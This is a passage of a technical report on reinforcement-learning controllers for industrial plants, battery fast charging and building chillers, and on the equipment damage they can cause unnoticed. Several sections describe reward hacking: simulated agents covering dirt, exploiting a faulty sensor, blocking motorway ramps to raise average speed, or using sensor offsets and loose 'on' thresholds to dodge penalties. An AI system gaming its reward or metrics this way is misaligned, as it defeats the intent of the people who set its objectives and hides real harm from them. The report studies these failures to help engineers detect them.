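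A short horizon matters much less if the reward penalizes damage when it happens rather than when its consequences appear. Ahmed and colleagues penalize each compressor start immediately, so their policies do not have to look ahead to the compressor's replacement. The penalty must cover the full later cost of the damage. If worn equipment wears faster, that includes the cost of the extra damage that today's damage will cause.

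Some decisions require predicting further ahead, even when the penalties are right. Before switching off a chiller under the two-hour rule, the chiller policy would have had to predict whether the remaining chillers could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. Its model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues used separate rules to decide how many chillers to run.

### Damage estimates that are noisy or open to gaming

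Penalizing a controller for damage requires an estimate of that damage, and random error in the estimate alone can cause harm. In simulation, a charging policy that used a noisy, unfiltered estimate of battery health wore the battery out sooner than conventional charging did.

Noise in the damage estimates can also bias the choice of action. Suppose a controller compares 100 actions that all do the same damage, and each damage estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10%. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 25% below the true damage, even though the individual estimates are unbiased. In practice, similar actions tend to have similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it, because the controller still tends to choose actions whose damage it underestimates.

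A policy can also lower the estimated damage without lowering the actual damage. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning agent that can raise its score by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. The heat-pump study has a similar loophole: a compressor given a near-zero command counts as running, which avoids the penalty for a start.

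A faulty sensor can turn a penalty into a reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a simulated walking robot that normally loses reward for high contact forces. When the robot moves fast enough and the force exceeds a threshold, a simulated fault adds ten times the force to its reward. Random movements are unlikely to trigger the fault, so a test that relied on them would probably miss it, but a policy could still discover it during longer training.

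Some measures of damage forget the past. The policy in the pumped-storage study receives what Kwon and colleagues call a degradation state, a moving average of their index:

D(t+1) = 0.98 × D(t) + 0.02 × index(t)

Half of the effect of any event disappears from D within about 35 seconds, so D falls during calm operation even though the metal does not recover. D is a reasonable measure of how hard the machine has been running recently, but a damage budget requires a running total.

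Other signals, such as vibration that occurs only at certain speeds, disappear as soon as the harmful operation stops. Maass shows that a controller without a memory of such a signal returns to the harmful work when the signal fades. Even when the signal changes its behaviour, the controller first switches to the best-paid work that has not yet triggered the signal, which may not be the gentlest. In simulations of 2,000 floor layers' knees, responding to the signal without remembering it added about one year to the average working life, while responding with memory added 4.4 years. Similarly, a plant controller penalised for vibration at one speed could move to the next most profitable speed, where it may cause wear that no sensor has yet detected.

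### Reward hacking and correlated proxies

RL researchers call it reward hacking when a policy finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the environment lacks a necessary constraint. Rewarding only energy savings is an example of the first, and overlooking a limit is an example of the second.

Laidlaw and colleagues formally define reward hacking in a way that suits replacing one controller with another. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the designer manages to write down. For a plant, the proxy might be the energy saved, and the true reward the energy saved minus the cost of damage. The old controller is the base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.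 Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for journey time when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited.

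Even a very high correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the old records gives little protection. Suppose an hour at 40 °C instead of 30 °C saves €0.50 of energy but uses up an extra €1 of equipment life. Weather changes unrelated to the temperature setting make the hourly energy bill vary with a standard deviation of €10. If the old controller spends one hour a day at 40 °C, the correlation is about 0.9998. A new controller that stays at 40 °C all day saves another €11.50 of energy a day but uses up another €23 of equipment life. The correlation was high because damage varied far less than the energy bill under the old controller.

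Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

G_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ G_proxy / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

G is the new policy's average gain over the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions is from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of the new policy's share of time in each combination of state and action to the base policy's share, averaged over the new policy's operation, minus 1.

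In the example, the new controller spends 24 times as large a share of its time at 40 °C as the old one, so χ² is 23. The gain in the proxy is about 0.048 standard deviations and the penalty for moving away from the old policy is about 0.096, so the right-hand side is about −0.048, which here equals the actual loss. In general, a positive value proves that the true reward has improved, but the reward has not necessarily fallen when the value is negative.

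The theorem is hard to apply directly to a plant. Calculating r requires damage data, or a damage law, for the period when the old controller ran. The states should also include hidden variables, such as crack length, which the logs do not contain. The theorem also requires the new policy to visit only states and actions that the old one visited, so it gives no guarantee for a controller at 39.5 °C if the old one ran only at 30 °C and 40 °C. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that the correlation does not restrict the true reward in states and actions the old policy never visited, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

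The theorem is more useful as a guide to what an approver should compare. Checking that the new controller's actions stay close to the old one's is not enough, as Laidlaw and colleagues show in a simulation of insulin treatment. Their proxy reward prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that tended to give only slightly less insulin at each step still let glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

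The training results in the same simulation follow this pattern. The base policy scored −72,600 on the true reward, and a policy trained on the proxy without restrictions scored −599,000. Penalising differences in individual actions gave −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy, while penalising differences in the states and actions visited gave −47,600, which was better than the base policy. An approver should therefore compare the resulting temperatures, running hours and starts even when the new setpoints are within a degree of the old ones.

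Recent work by Liu and colleagues goes further by training a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. In one version, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the designer can see which features would hurt the policy most. For a plant, these features could be the drivers in a damage law. Across five simulated environments, their methods had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

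Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes will cause catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the right degree of optimisation produces useful results. They study systems far more capable than a plant controller, so the theorem does not predict what a chiller policy will do. But it is a reason to repeat the damage checks after further training, even if an earlier version of the policy did no harm.

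### When ordinary limits are enough

Running equipment close to a limit is often safe because the limit already includes a safety margin. If the manufacturer rates a part for continuous operation at 40 °C throughout its planned life, a controller that holds 39.5 °C uses up some of the margin but causes no early failure. There is much less reason to rely on the margin if the limit was meant for short periods, or only to prevent immediate failure.

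Conventional controllers also wear equipment, so the fair comparison is between an RL controller's damage and the old controller's, not zero. In the heat-pump study, one RL policy kept the compressor on and varied its output, which eliminated the conventional controller's starts under the study's generous definition of "on". The policy that reached 4.29 starts a day had the same reward and differed only in its learning algorithm, so an engineer has to count the starts rather than infer them from the reward.

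Kwon and colleagues also trained a policy whose reward included their damage index. It reduced the index by 73% in normal conditions and 56% under sharp changes in demand, compared with the fixed-speed controller. Almost all of the reduction came from running the pump closer to its most efficient speed. The part of the index due to changes in power and vane movement stayed about the same or rose slightly. The benefit therefore depends on how much damage inefficient running causes, and the researchers chose its weight in the index themselves.

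The size of the benefit is also uncertain for other reasons. In a separate sensitivity test, the reduction was only about 20% in normal conditions and between 40% and 49% under sharp changes in demand. Some of the reduction comes from varying the pump's speed, which the conventional controller could not do. A model predictive controller that could also vary the speed reduced the index by 55% in normal conditions, though it delivered the promised power less accurately.

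Optimisation is most likely to protect equipment when the cheapest operation is also the gentlest. Inefficient flow through a pump wastes energy and can erode the metal, so saving energy there should also reduce wear. In the 40 °C example, running hotter produces the saving but wears the equipment faster. Before a trial, an engineer can work out how the pursuit of savings will change each driver of damage. If a driver will move towards a limit, the engineer should calculate the damage from staying at that limit for the whole planned life. If the total exceeds the damage budget, the controller also needs a restriction on accumulated damage.

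## Batteries: fast charging and lithium plating

Like the controllers in the previous section, a battery charger rewarded for speed gains by running close to its limits. *Constrained optimal control of monotone systems with applications to battery fast-charging* (Drummond, Courtier and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best charge never has a final stretch in which it stays clear of all its limits. The proof applies to cell models in which more current raises every voltage and temperature. If the limits include voltage and temperature but not lithium plating, nothing in the optimisation penalises plating.

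### Two ways to lose lithium

A lithium-ion cell has two porous electrodes with a liquid electrolyte between them. Charging moves lithium ions from the positive electrode, through the electrolyte, into the negative electrode, or anode, which is usually graphite. Two side reactions at the graphite surface take lithium out of use.

The electrolyte is unstable at the low potential of charged graphite, so some of it decomposes there during the first few cycles. The products form a thin solid layer, the solid-electrolyte interphase (SEI), which lets ions through but mostly blocks electrons. This slows further decomposition but doesn't stop it. The layer keeps thickening, which consumes lithium that could have carried charge and raises the cell's resistance (Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*). Heat and faster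 charging both speed up its growth.

Plating starts when lithium ions reach the graphite anode faster than it can take them in. Each ion has to enter the graphite and then move inwards to make room for the next. At a high current, the surface fills up and its potential drops. Once it drops below the potential of lithium metal, ions can deposit on the surface as metal. Plating is more likely in the cold, because the ions enter and move more slowly, and when the anode is nearly full, because it has less room.

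Some of the plated lithium dissolves and becomes usable again. Some reacts with the electrolyte and forms more SEI, and some loses electrical contact with the graphite and becomes "dead" lithium. In the worst case, lithium metal grows through the separator between the electrodes and short-circuits the cell.

Because heat favours SEI growth and cold favours plating, an upper limit on temperature protects against the first and does nothing about the second.

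### Why the car's sensors miss plating

The quantity that determines whether plating can occur is the anode overpotential:

η = φ_s − φ_e

Here φ_s is the potential of the graphite and φ_e is that of the electrolyte beside it, both measured against lithium metal. A fuller version also subtracts the voltage drop across the SEI. Plating is favourable when η is below zero and speeds up exponentially as η falls. Under the usual rate law at 25 °C, with a typical coefficient of 0.5, a further 20 mV drop in η makes plating about 1.5 times as fast.

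A car measures voltage, current and temperature. The voltage at the cell's terminals is the difference between the two electrodes:

V = φ_positive − φ_negative

A cell voltage reading of 4.10 V could mean 4.15 V at the positive electrode and +0.05 V at the anode, which is safe, or 4.05 V and −0.05 V, which allows plating. A laboratory can tell the two cases apart with a reference electrode.

Weihan Li (2024) points out that plating depends on the local anode potential, so one part of an electrode can plate even when the potential at the reference electrode looks safe. Cells in a pack also differ. *From state estimation to active intelligence*, a review of battery management for electric vehicles, says that the most vulnerable cell, rather than the pack average, sets the safe current.

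### A voltage boundary that follows the battery's age

Yuan and colleagues needed something a car could compute in place of the overpotential. They first simulated a controller that had access to the overpotential and held it at +0.01 V. They recorded the terminal voltage at the end of each charge until the cell's SoH had fallen below 80%. This produced a table that gives a voltage for each SoH, with the voltage rising as the cell ages. They saw the same trend in a real three-electrode cell at 25 °C, though it was a different type of cell from the simulated one.

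The RL policy receives the terminal voltage, the state of charge (SoC, how full the battery is) and a filtered estimate of SoH. Every 20 seconds it chooses a current between 0 and 10 A. At 10 A, a new cell of this type would fill from empty in half an hour. Each charge under the policy's control goes from 20% to 80% SoC. The reward at each step is the sum of four terms:

speed: −2 × (distance from 80% SoC, as a fraction)

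voltage: −5 × (volts above the boundary for the estimated SoH)

health: −0.55 × (I/5)^1.5 − 0.05 × ρ

smoothness: −0.15 × (change in current since the last step, in amperes)

I is the current in amperes, and ρ compares the recent decline in SoH with a reference rate of 20% over 600 cycles. Completing a charge adds an extra 20 points, and stopping early subtracts at least 20. These weights make the voltage term fairly weak. At 9 A the current penalty is about 1.3 per step, and the voltage would have to exceed the boundary by 0.27 V for its penalty to match that.

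Yuan and colleagues trained and tested on an electrochemical model with published ageing parameters for the LG M50, the 5 Ah cell from the start of the report. Training took 2,000 charges, with a new simulated cell each time SoH fell below 70%. The tests ended at 80% SoH.

### How long the simulated battery lasted

The results below are for 2% random error in the SoH estimate.

| Charging method | Average time (minutes) | Life (EFC) |
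|---|---|---|
| Standard: 9 A, then constant voltage at 4.13 V | 26.20 | 902 |
| Standard, with a voltage limit that follows SoH | 24.47 | 873 |
| MPC with a voltage limit that follows SoH | 23.06 | 875 |
| Fixed profile: 9 A, 7 A, then 4 A | 26.86 | 1,074 |
| RL, unfiltered SoH, speed and voltage terms only | 24.88 | 679 |
| The same rewards with filtered SoH | 24.79 | 1,017 |
| RL, all four terms, moving-average filter | 25.97 | 1,096 |
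| RL, all four terms, Kalman filter | 26.03 | 1,071 |

The best RL result is 21% more cycles than standard charging at nearly the same speed. Filtering the SoH estimate accounts for 338 of the cycles gained in the rise from 679 to 1,096 EFC, and the added reward terms account for the other 79.

The fixed profile is harder for RL to beat than standard charging. It uses 9 A up to 40% SoC, 7 A up to 60% and 4 A up to 80%, and it needs neither training nor an estimate of SoH. It came within 2% of the best RL policy. When Yuan and colleagues trained the Kalman-filter version five times from different random starts, the average life was 1,018 EFC, with a standard deviation of 92. This average is 13% better than standard charging and 5% worse than the fixed profile. They did not repeat the training for the unfiltered version, so part of its poor result may be bad luck.

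In the same repeated runs, the average life rose to 1,129 EFC when the error in the SoH estimate was 5% instead of 2%, and charges took about a minute longer. The difference could be chance (p = 0.056), but the runs show no sign that a noisier estimate shortens the battery's life once a filter is in place.

Plating continued under the better policies. The lowest overpotential in each charge, averaged over the cell's life, was −0.082 V with the Kalman-filter policy and −0.102 V with standard charging. All the charges met the hard limit of 4.5 V. In three further training runs, the highest voltage averaged only 4.26 V, so the limit was too high to affect plating. Yuan and colleagues say their policy does not guarantee that plating won't occur, and they accept some plating in exchange for a fast charge.

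Every test ran until the cell had lost a fifth of its capacity, so the total loss to plating is bound to be similar for all methods. The loss per equivalent full cycle is more informative. It was 0.83 mAh with the Kalman-filter policy, 17% less than with standard charging.

These figures depend heavily on the plating model. Plating caused about 96% of the combined loss from plating and SEI growth. The model treats all plated lithium as permanently lost, although real cells recover some of it. The published parameters reproduce real discharge curves, but nobody has checked the predicted lifetimes against real cells.

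The policy's biggest limitation for use in a car is that it has no temperature input, so it could not slow charging in response to cold. The simulation held temperature constant, on the assumption that the vehicle's thermal system would do the same. Yuan and colleagues say that handling varying temperatures would require a new state variable, new limits, a different ageing model and retraining.

In an earlier version of the work, the battery lasted 703 EFC under the RL policy and 572 under standard charging, both with charges of about 24 minutes. Chalmers University of Technology's *AI extends EV battery lifetime by nearly 23 percent* announced this result. In the same version, a simple controller with access to the simulated overpotential reached 1,009 EFC and charged in 22.4 minutes, although it let the overpotential fall to −0.05 V and so did not avoid plating either. Measuring the overpotential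 extended battery life far more than using RL without that measurement. The battery's life under standard charging changed from 572 to 902 EFC between the two versions, which is a good reason to trust the comparisons within each version more than the absolute lifetimes.

### Does the policy plan for old age?

The Kalman-filter policy charged new cells quickly and old ones more slowly, especially below 90% state of health. Yuan and colleagues describe the slower charging as "arising naturally from the long-horizon objective", but the way they trained the policy makes that unlikely.

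Each training episode was a single charge of roughly 78 steps. Even if the return had included later charges, the discount factor of 0.995 would have given the next charge a weight of 0.68 and one ten charges later a weight of 0.02. The battery lasts for well over a thousand charges, and each one lowers its state of health by only about 0.015%, so training gave the policy almost no signal that gentle charging extends battery life.

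The reward for a single charge already explains much of the policy's behaviour. Take only the speed term and the current penalty, and let g be the distance from 80% SoC. Each step then costs 2g + 0.55 × (I/5)^1.5. The number of steps needed to add a given amount of charge is proportional to 1/I, so the best current is the one that minimises the cost per step divided by I. Ignoring discounting, this gives

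I = 5 × (7.27 × g)^(2/3), up to the maximum of 10 A

The best current is therefore 10 A until about 40% SoC, 8.4 A at 50%, 6.4 A at 60% and 4.0 A at 70%. This is close to the fixed three-stage profile and resembles the stepped pattern the trained policy produced.

Age does not appear in this formula, so the voltage term is the most likely reason that old cells charge more slowly. Resistance rises as a cell ages, so the same current produces a higher voltage, while the boundary rises by only about 0.03 V over the cell's life in the earlier version of the work. The wear trend ρ probably has the opposite effect. It depends on past charges and stays constant during the present one, so when wear has been fast, the policy can reduce the total penalty only by finishing sooner.

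Tests with parts of the reward removed fit this account reasonably well. Removing the health term shortened average life by 12% and made charges 17% shorter. Removing the voltage term shortened average life by only 2.5%, but the overpotential went lower and the results varied more between training runs. Each test had just three runs.

A direct check would be to retrain the policy with a discount factor of 0.95, which shortens the effective horizon to about seven minutes. If the policy still charged old cells more slowly, long-term planning could not be the reason. This matters to anyone approving such a charger, because caution that comes from a voltage table depends on the quality of that table and could disappear if the table was made for another type of cell.

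### From voltage limits to models of ageing

Early RL chargers enforced limits only on quantities that a car can measure. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fast Charging Control Strategy for Li-ion Batteries*, Park, Pozzi and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on a simulated cell to charge as quickly as possible, with penalties for exceeding voltage and temperature limits. They believed this was the first use of RL for fast charging under safety constraints. One version of the policy received all the internal states of the simulated cell, and another received only its state of charge and temperature. The reward did not include plating, although they named it as a danger of aggressive charging.

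*Optimal Charging Method for Effective Li-ion Battery Life Extension* (2020) lets the user set the charging time and uses a policy that minimises the ageing an electrochemical model predicts. A driver who parks overnight does not need a 25-minute charge, so this approach avoids the unnecessary damage of charging that fast.

Later work added stronger protection against breaking limits. *Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols* (2024) uses a statistical model to estimate which currents are safe and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Coppola and colleagues point out that its constraints leave out ageing.

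Coppola and colleagues include capacity loss in the reward and add a statistical guarantee. They train several policies on a detailed cell model and use the first measurements of each charge to choose among them. They then simulate many charges, with starting conditions and manufacturing parameters drawn at random, and use the results to build a simplified model of everything the cell did. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − β, that a new charge drawn in the same way will behave as the simplified model allows with probability at least 1 − ε. If all the behaviour in the simplified model meets the limits on charging time, safety and ageing, the new charge probably will too.

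The guarantee is useful because it holds for any distribution of the random draws. But it applies to a simulated cell whose only ageing is SEI growth, so a charge could satisfy the guarantee and still plate lithium.

Coppola and colleagues also cite tests in which MPC with a similarly detailed cell model took 45 to 65 seconds per optimisation, too slow for a controller that must choose a current every 20 seconds.

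### Batteries that store energy for the grid

A storage battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. If the battery charges over several hours, plating matters less, and the number and depth of its cycles matter more. *Improved Deep Q-Network for User-Side Battery Energy Storage Charging and Discharging Strategy* applies RL to storage in industrial parks, with a battery rated for more than 2,000 full cycles. At one cycle a day, 2,000 cycles take about five and a half years.

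A battery's cycle-life rating gives a simple price for wear. If a battery costs €200 per kWh of capacity and is rated for 2,000 full cycles, each kWh delivered uses up €0.10 of battery. A policy that buys electricity at €0.20 per kWh and sells it at €0.25 appears to make €0.05 per kWh, but it loses €0.05 when the reward includes wear.

Shallow cycles often do less damage in proportion to their depth than deep ones. If cycle life follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, two half-depth cycles use up about 71% as much life as one full cycle. Estimating their damage correctly requires rainflow counting. According to Yuan and colleagues, recent RL work that considers ageing over a battery's life concentrates on scheduling and energy costs, and leaves out the electrochemical limits that fast charging requires.

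RL can also divide a load among several batteries. *A Prescriptive Dirichlet Power Allocation Policy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, compared with equal sharing, its policy extended the working cycle by 15.2% with four batteries and by 151% with four unequally worn second-life batteries. The working cycle ends when a battery runs out of charge, so these figures don't measure how many years the batteries last. The policy also changed the shares frequently, which adds small cycles that an operator would have to count before concluding that the policy limits wear.

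### Tests on real cells and commercial use

Researchers have run RL chargers on real cells, but the published tests are short compared with a battery's life. *Reinforcement Learning for Health-Aware Charging Regulation in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (Zhong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that limits both the plating current and the mechanical stress that cracks electrode particles. The paper reports that, in experiments, the policy charged quickly and reduced ageing compared with conventional methods.

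In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, the measured differences were small. Over 100 fast charges of lithium iron phosphate cells, state of health fell by 0.88% with an RL policy, 0.86% with model predictive control and 1.01% with a conventional charger of similar speed. The researchers described the RL policy's advantage over the conventional charger as a 14.8% longer life, which assumes that later cycles follow the same trend as the first 100. Their ageing model had predicted a loss of 1.21% for the RL policy, so its error was more than twice the measured advantage.

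Chalmers University of Technology says the next step is to test Yuan and colleagues' policy on physical batteries. Such a test is quite feasible, because a cell would take roughly five months to reach the end of its life under the paper's cycle of charging, discharging and resting.

As of December 2026, no RL charger appears to be in commercial service, though manufacturers publish little about their charging software. CORDIS's *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Battery Management System for Electric Vehicles* describes DeepBMS, an EU-funded research project on RL for electric-vehicle batteries. In January 2026, Electra Vehicles (2026) announced the "successful validation" of an AI-driven battery management system. Validation is well short of use in customers' cars, and an AI-driven system need not use RL.

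Conventional charging has practical advantages even if reinforcement learning extends battery life in simulation. *From state estimation to active intelligence* describes conventional charging as simple, certifiable and robust. The review recommends calculating separate current limits for voltage, temperature, plating risk, pack power, differences between cells, and uncertainty. The lowest limit could then cap the current whichever controller is used, and an approver could check each limit without understanding the policy.

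### Finding the damage

A test on real cells must measure what the charger did to them, and the basic method is a reference capacity test. The tester charges the cell fully, discharges it slowly at a controlled temperature and measures how much charge comes out. Yuan and colleagues simulate one at the start of each cell's life, with a discharge lasting about five hours. Repeating the test every 50 or 100 cycles shows how much capacity the cell has lost, but not why.

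Small differences between chargers take time to appear in such tests. In the simulations, the Kalman-filter policy and standard charging differed by about 0.18 mAh of capacity loss per EFC. If each test has an error of 0.5%, or 25 mAh, the difference between two cells has an error of about 35 mAh. The difference in capacity loss would take about 400 EFC to reach twice that error. Real cells also vary, so the tester needs several for each charger. Some of them should already be old, because tests on new cells alone cannot evaluate a policy that charges old cells differently.

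Voltage relaxation can reveal plating soon after it happens. When charging stops, the voltage of a healthy cell falls smoothly towards its resting value. If lithium has just plated onto the anode, it dissolves and enters the graphite, keeping the anode close to the potential of lithium metal until the plated lithium is gone. This produces a shoulder in the voltage curve, which is easier to see as a peak or dip in the rate of change. A similar shoulder can appear if the cell is discharged immediately after charging.

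This method needs no special electrode, so a car could use it while parked after a charge. However, it detects only lithium that can still dissolve, so it misses dead lithium. Small deposits may also disappear too quickly to leave a clear shoulder in the curve, especially in a warm cell, so a normal curve does not prove that the charge was free of plating.

Incremental-capacity analysis shows the accumulated effects of ageing. The tester charges or discharges the cell slowly and plots dQ/dV, the charge passed per unit change in voltage. The curve has peaks where the electrode materials change phase. These peaks shift and shrink as the cell ages, and the pattern of changes helps to distinguish a loss of usable lithium from a loss of electrode material. Plating and SEI growth both consume lithium, so the tester often cannot tell them apart from the curve alone, but rapid lithium loss after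 fast charging in the cold points towards plating.

Opening the cell gives the most direct evidence of plating. Technicians discharge it, cut it open in an inert gas such as argon and examine the anode, where plated lithium often appears as grey or silvery patches. Microscopy shows where the metal lies, and chemical analysis can estimate how much there is. Because a teardown destroys the cell, a laboratory tracking plating over time needs extra cells so it can open a few from each charging method at several stages, including some before capacity tests show any difference.

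## Buildings: heat pumps and chiller plants

RL has progressed further in buildings than in batteries, with policies running real chiller plants and heat pumps in closed loop. The hidden damage is also more varied. Compressors and valves wear out, mould can grow on the walls of a cool room, and a hot-water tank kept lukewarm can breed bacteria that make people ill. Most of these controllers work under limits on room or water temperature, which are poor indicators of this damage.

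### Putting a price on compressor starts

Ahmed and colleagues trained two heat-pump policies in simulation, one with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both used the same reward, which penalised discomfort, electricity use and compressor starts. The table compares them with the conventional controller over a fortnight of peak heating demand and a fortnight of typical demand. Discomfort is in degree-hours, so an hour spent 1 °C outside the comfort range counts as 1.

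| Controller | Starts a day (peak / typical) | Discomfort (peak / typical) | Electricity cost against conventional (peak / typical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.07 / 1.50 | 8.4 / 9.4 | – |
| SAC | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 6.3 | +11% / +53% |
| PPO | 4.29 / 2.64 | 6.9 / 9.1 | −31% / −38% |

The price of a start, €0.0133, was probably too low to matter much. The reward weighted one euro the same as one degree-hour, so a start reduced the reward as much as leaving the house 1 °C too cold for 48 seconds, though restarts within an hour cost more. The paper attributes the different behaviour to the algorithms. SAC rewards varied actions during training, which favours intermediate compressor speeds, while PPO drifted towards fully on and fully off. The paper reports no policy trained without the start price, so it is unclear whether the price had any effect.

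SAC's count of zero also depends on treating the compressor as "on" whenever the command exceeded 0.1% of its capacity. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is too low. Real variable-speed compressors need at least 10% to 20% to run steadily, and SAC's average command in the typical fortnight was only 9.8%. A compressor that can't run below 20% would have to run about half the time to deliver the same heat. With one-hour runs, it would start about 12 times a day, eight times as often as under the conventional controller. With much longer runs, it might start only once or twice a day. The simulation doesn't show how often a real compressor would start, because it accepted commands that real hardware could not follow.

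The comparison was also uneven, because under the conventional controller the heat pump counted as on only when it drew more than 50 W. A fairer test would apply one power threshold to every controller and treat any command below the compressor's minimum as off in the simulator.

The paper also calculates that SAC's avoided starts were worth €0.20 over the peak fortnight, twice the €0.10 that SAC added to the electricity bill. The electricity figure is almost certainly too low. In the same results, the conventional heat pump uses about 3.5 kWh over two weeks of peak heating, an average of 10 W, which is far too little to heat a house. The numbers make sense if they are per square metre of floor, which is how BOPTEST, the simulator used in these tests, normally reports energy and cost. In a 100 m² house, the extra electricity would then cost about €10, or fifty times the value of the avoided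 starts. SAC did keep the house much more comfortable, but the savings in compressor wear did not cover the extra electricity.

Ahmed and colleagues offer indirect evidence that starts wear out compressors. They cite three studies from 2007 and 2011, which they describe as showing how variable-speed control reduces starts and improves seasonal efficiency. A company that maintains many heat pumps could provide stronger evidence by comparing its compressor replacement records with the number of starts each unit had logged.

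### How the chiller trials protected the equipment

In chiller trials described in 2022, Luo and colleagues protected the compressors with fixed rules and left wear out of the reward, which counted only energy. Ten neural networks with the same structure but different random starting weights predicted the 24 sensor readings that had limits. For each reading, the software added one standard deviation of the predictions to their average as a safety margin, then compared the result with the limit. From the actions that remained at each five-minute step, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty.

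One standard deviation is a thin margin, because even if the spread matched the true prediction error and the errors followed a normal distribution, an action at the edge of what the software allowed would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The controller also tried a promising but uncertain action in 5% of steps, or about 14 a day, to gather data.

The paper does not list all 83 constraints, but it describes several that could affect wear or moisture.

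| Rule | Possible damage | How the controller applied it |
|---|---|---|
| A chiller may switch on and off at most once every two hours | Wear from compressor starts | Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers |
| Chillers share the running time over several weeks | Early wear of the most used machine | The policy did not control the order of the chillers |
| Condenser water flow stays between 44 and 341 litres a second | Erosion at high flow, deposits at low flow | Software excluded other values |
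| Supply water stays below a maximum temperature, 7.2 °C in one example | Damp air, because warmer coils remove less moisture | Prediction plus the uncertainty margin |

Luo and colleagues explain the first two rules in terms of switching and running time. The damage listed in the last two rows is an inference from how such plants work. The policy could also switch pumps and cooling towers, but the paper mentions no minimum running time for them. Anyone approving a similar controller should check that it has one.

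The supply temperature limit depended on an accurate sensor. At one point, the sensors inside the chillers read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the 7.2 °C limit applied. The policy learned to set the chillers to 8.3 °C, which the shared sensor read as 7.2 °C. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the chillers' sensors were wrong. But if the shared sensor was reading low, the building received water that was 1.1 °C too warm, and its cooling coils removed less moisture from the air. The policy's reward did not distinguish the two cases, so an engineer would have had to check the sensors against a reference thermometer.

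Some of the energy savings came from moving work between machines. The policy often ran the cooling towers harder to supply colder water to the chillers' condensers, which reduced the power the compressors needed. This probably eased the load on the compressors but increased wear on the tower fans. Fans are usually much cheaper to replace than compressors, so the trade may well have been worthwhile, but the trials did not measure it.

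The sites were a university and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The policy and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This method is sound for comparing energy use, but it cannot attribute slow wear to either controller because both ran the same machines. The old controller had been tuned before the trials, so the savings of 9% and 13% were over a reasonably good baseline.

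### How much is left to save

Whether extra wear is worth accepting depends partly on how much more energy a policy saves than a good conventional rule, and the difference may be very small. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated cooling systems for an office building in Brisbane. In one test, RL chose the condenser water temperature and the number of chillers each hour. It used 2.9% less energy than a fixed temperature setting, practically matching the best schedule an exhaustive search could find. But a simple rule that kept the condenser water 4 °C above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (the lowest temperature evaporation can reach) saved 1.6%.

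The RL policy used 165 kWh less than this rule in the test week. At AUD 0.26 per kWh, a price from the paper's other tests, that saves about AUD 43. If the policy added one chiller start each working day, wear costing more than about AUD 8.60 per start would outweigh the saving. The paper does not report starts, so it does not show whether the saving exceeds the cost of any added wear.

In a second test, RL chose the chilled-water temperature and cut energy use by only 0.18%. Two common rules for raising this temperature used slightly more energy than leaving it fixed, because warmer water required more pumping. At high load, the RL policy chose colder water than the fixed setting, which would also have helped dry the air. Saving energy does not always make buildings damper, but an engineer has to check each plant.

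The potential savings were much larger when the plant could store chilled water. RL cut the weekly cost by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the better of two rules and 17.4% for a schedule calculated with perfect knowledge of the future. Zhao and colleagues also found that RL quickly exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling in the model. They caught these errors by reporting each controller's highest supply temperature and the amount of cooling it failed to deliver.

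*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) reports a much larger saving. Its RL policy used 28% less electricity over two months than an Australian university's rule-based controller, apparently in a simulation built from the plant's records. The reward included a mild penalty for frequent chiller switching, but the paper does not report how often the chillers switched.

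The policy also ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the old controller did. Musgrave and colleagues say this happened only briefly, when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling. Low load can make a chiller cycle on and off or, in some types, make the flow through the compressor unstable. Three of the four chillers had a capacity of 1,700 kW and a minimum load of 20%, or 340 kW, so they could not supply less than 300 kW without going below their minimum. The fourth, a 710 kW chiller with a minimum of 142 kW, could have covered most of that range. A rule assigning low loads to the small chiller might have prevented many of the violations.

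### Field trials in homes and hotels

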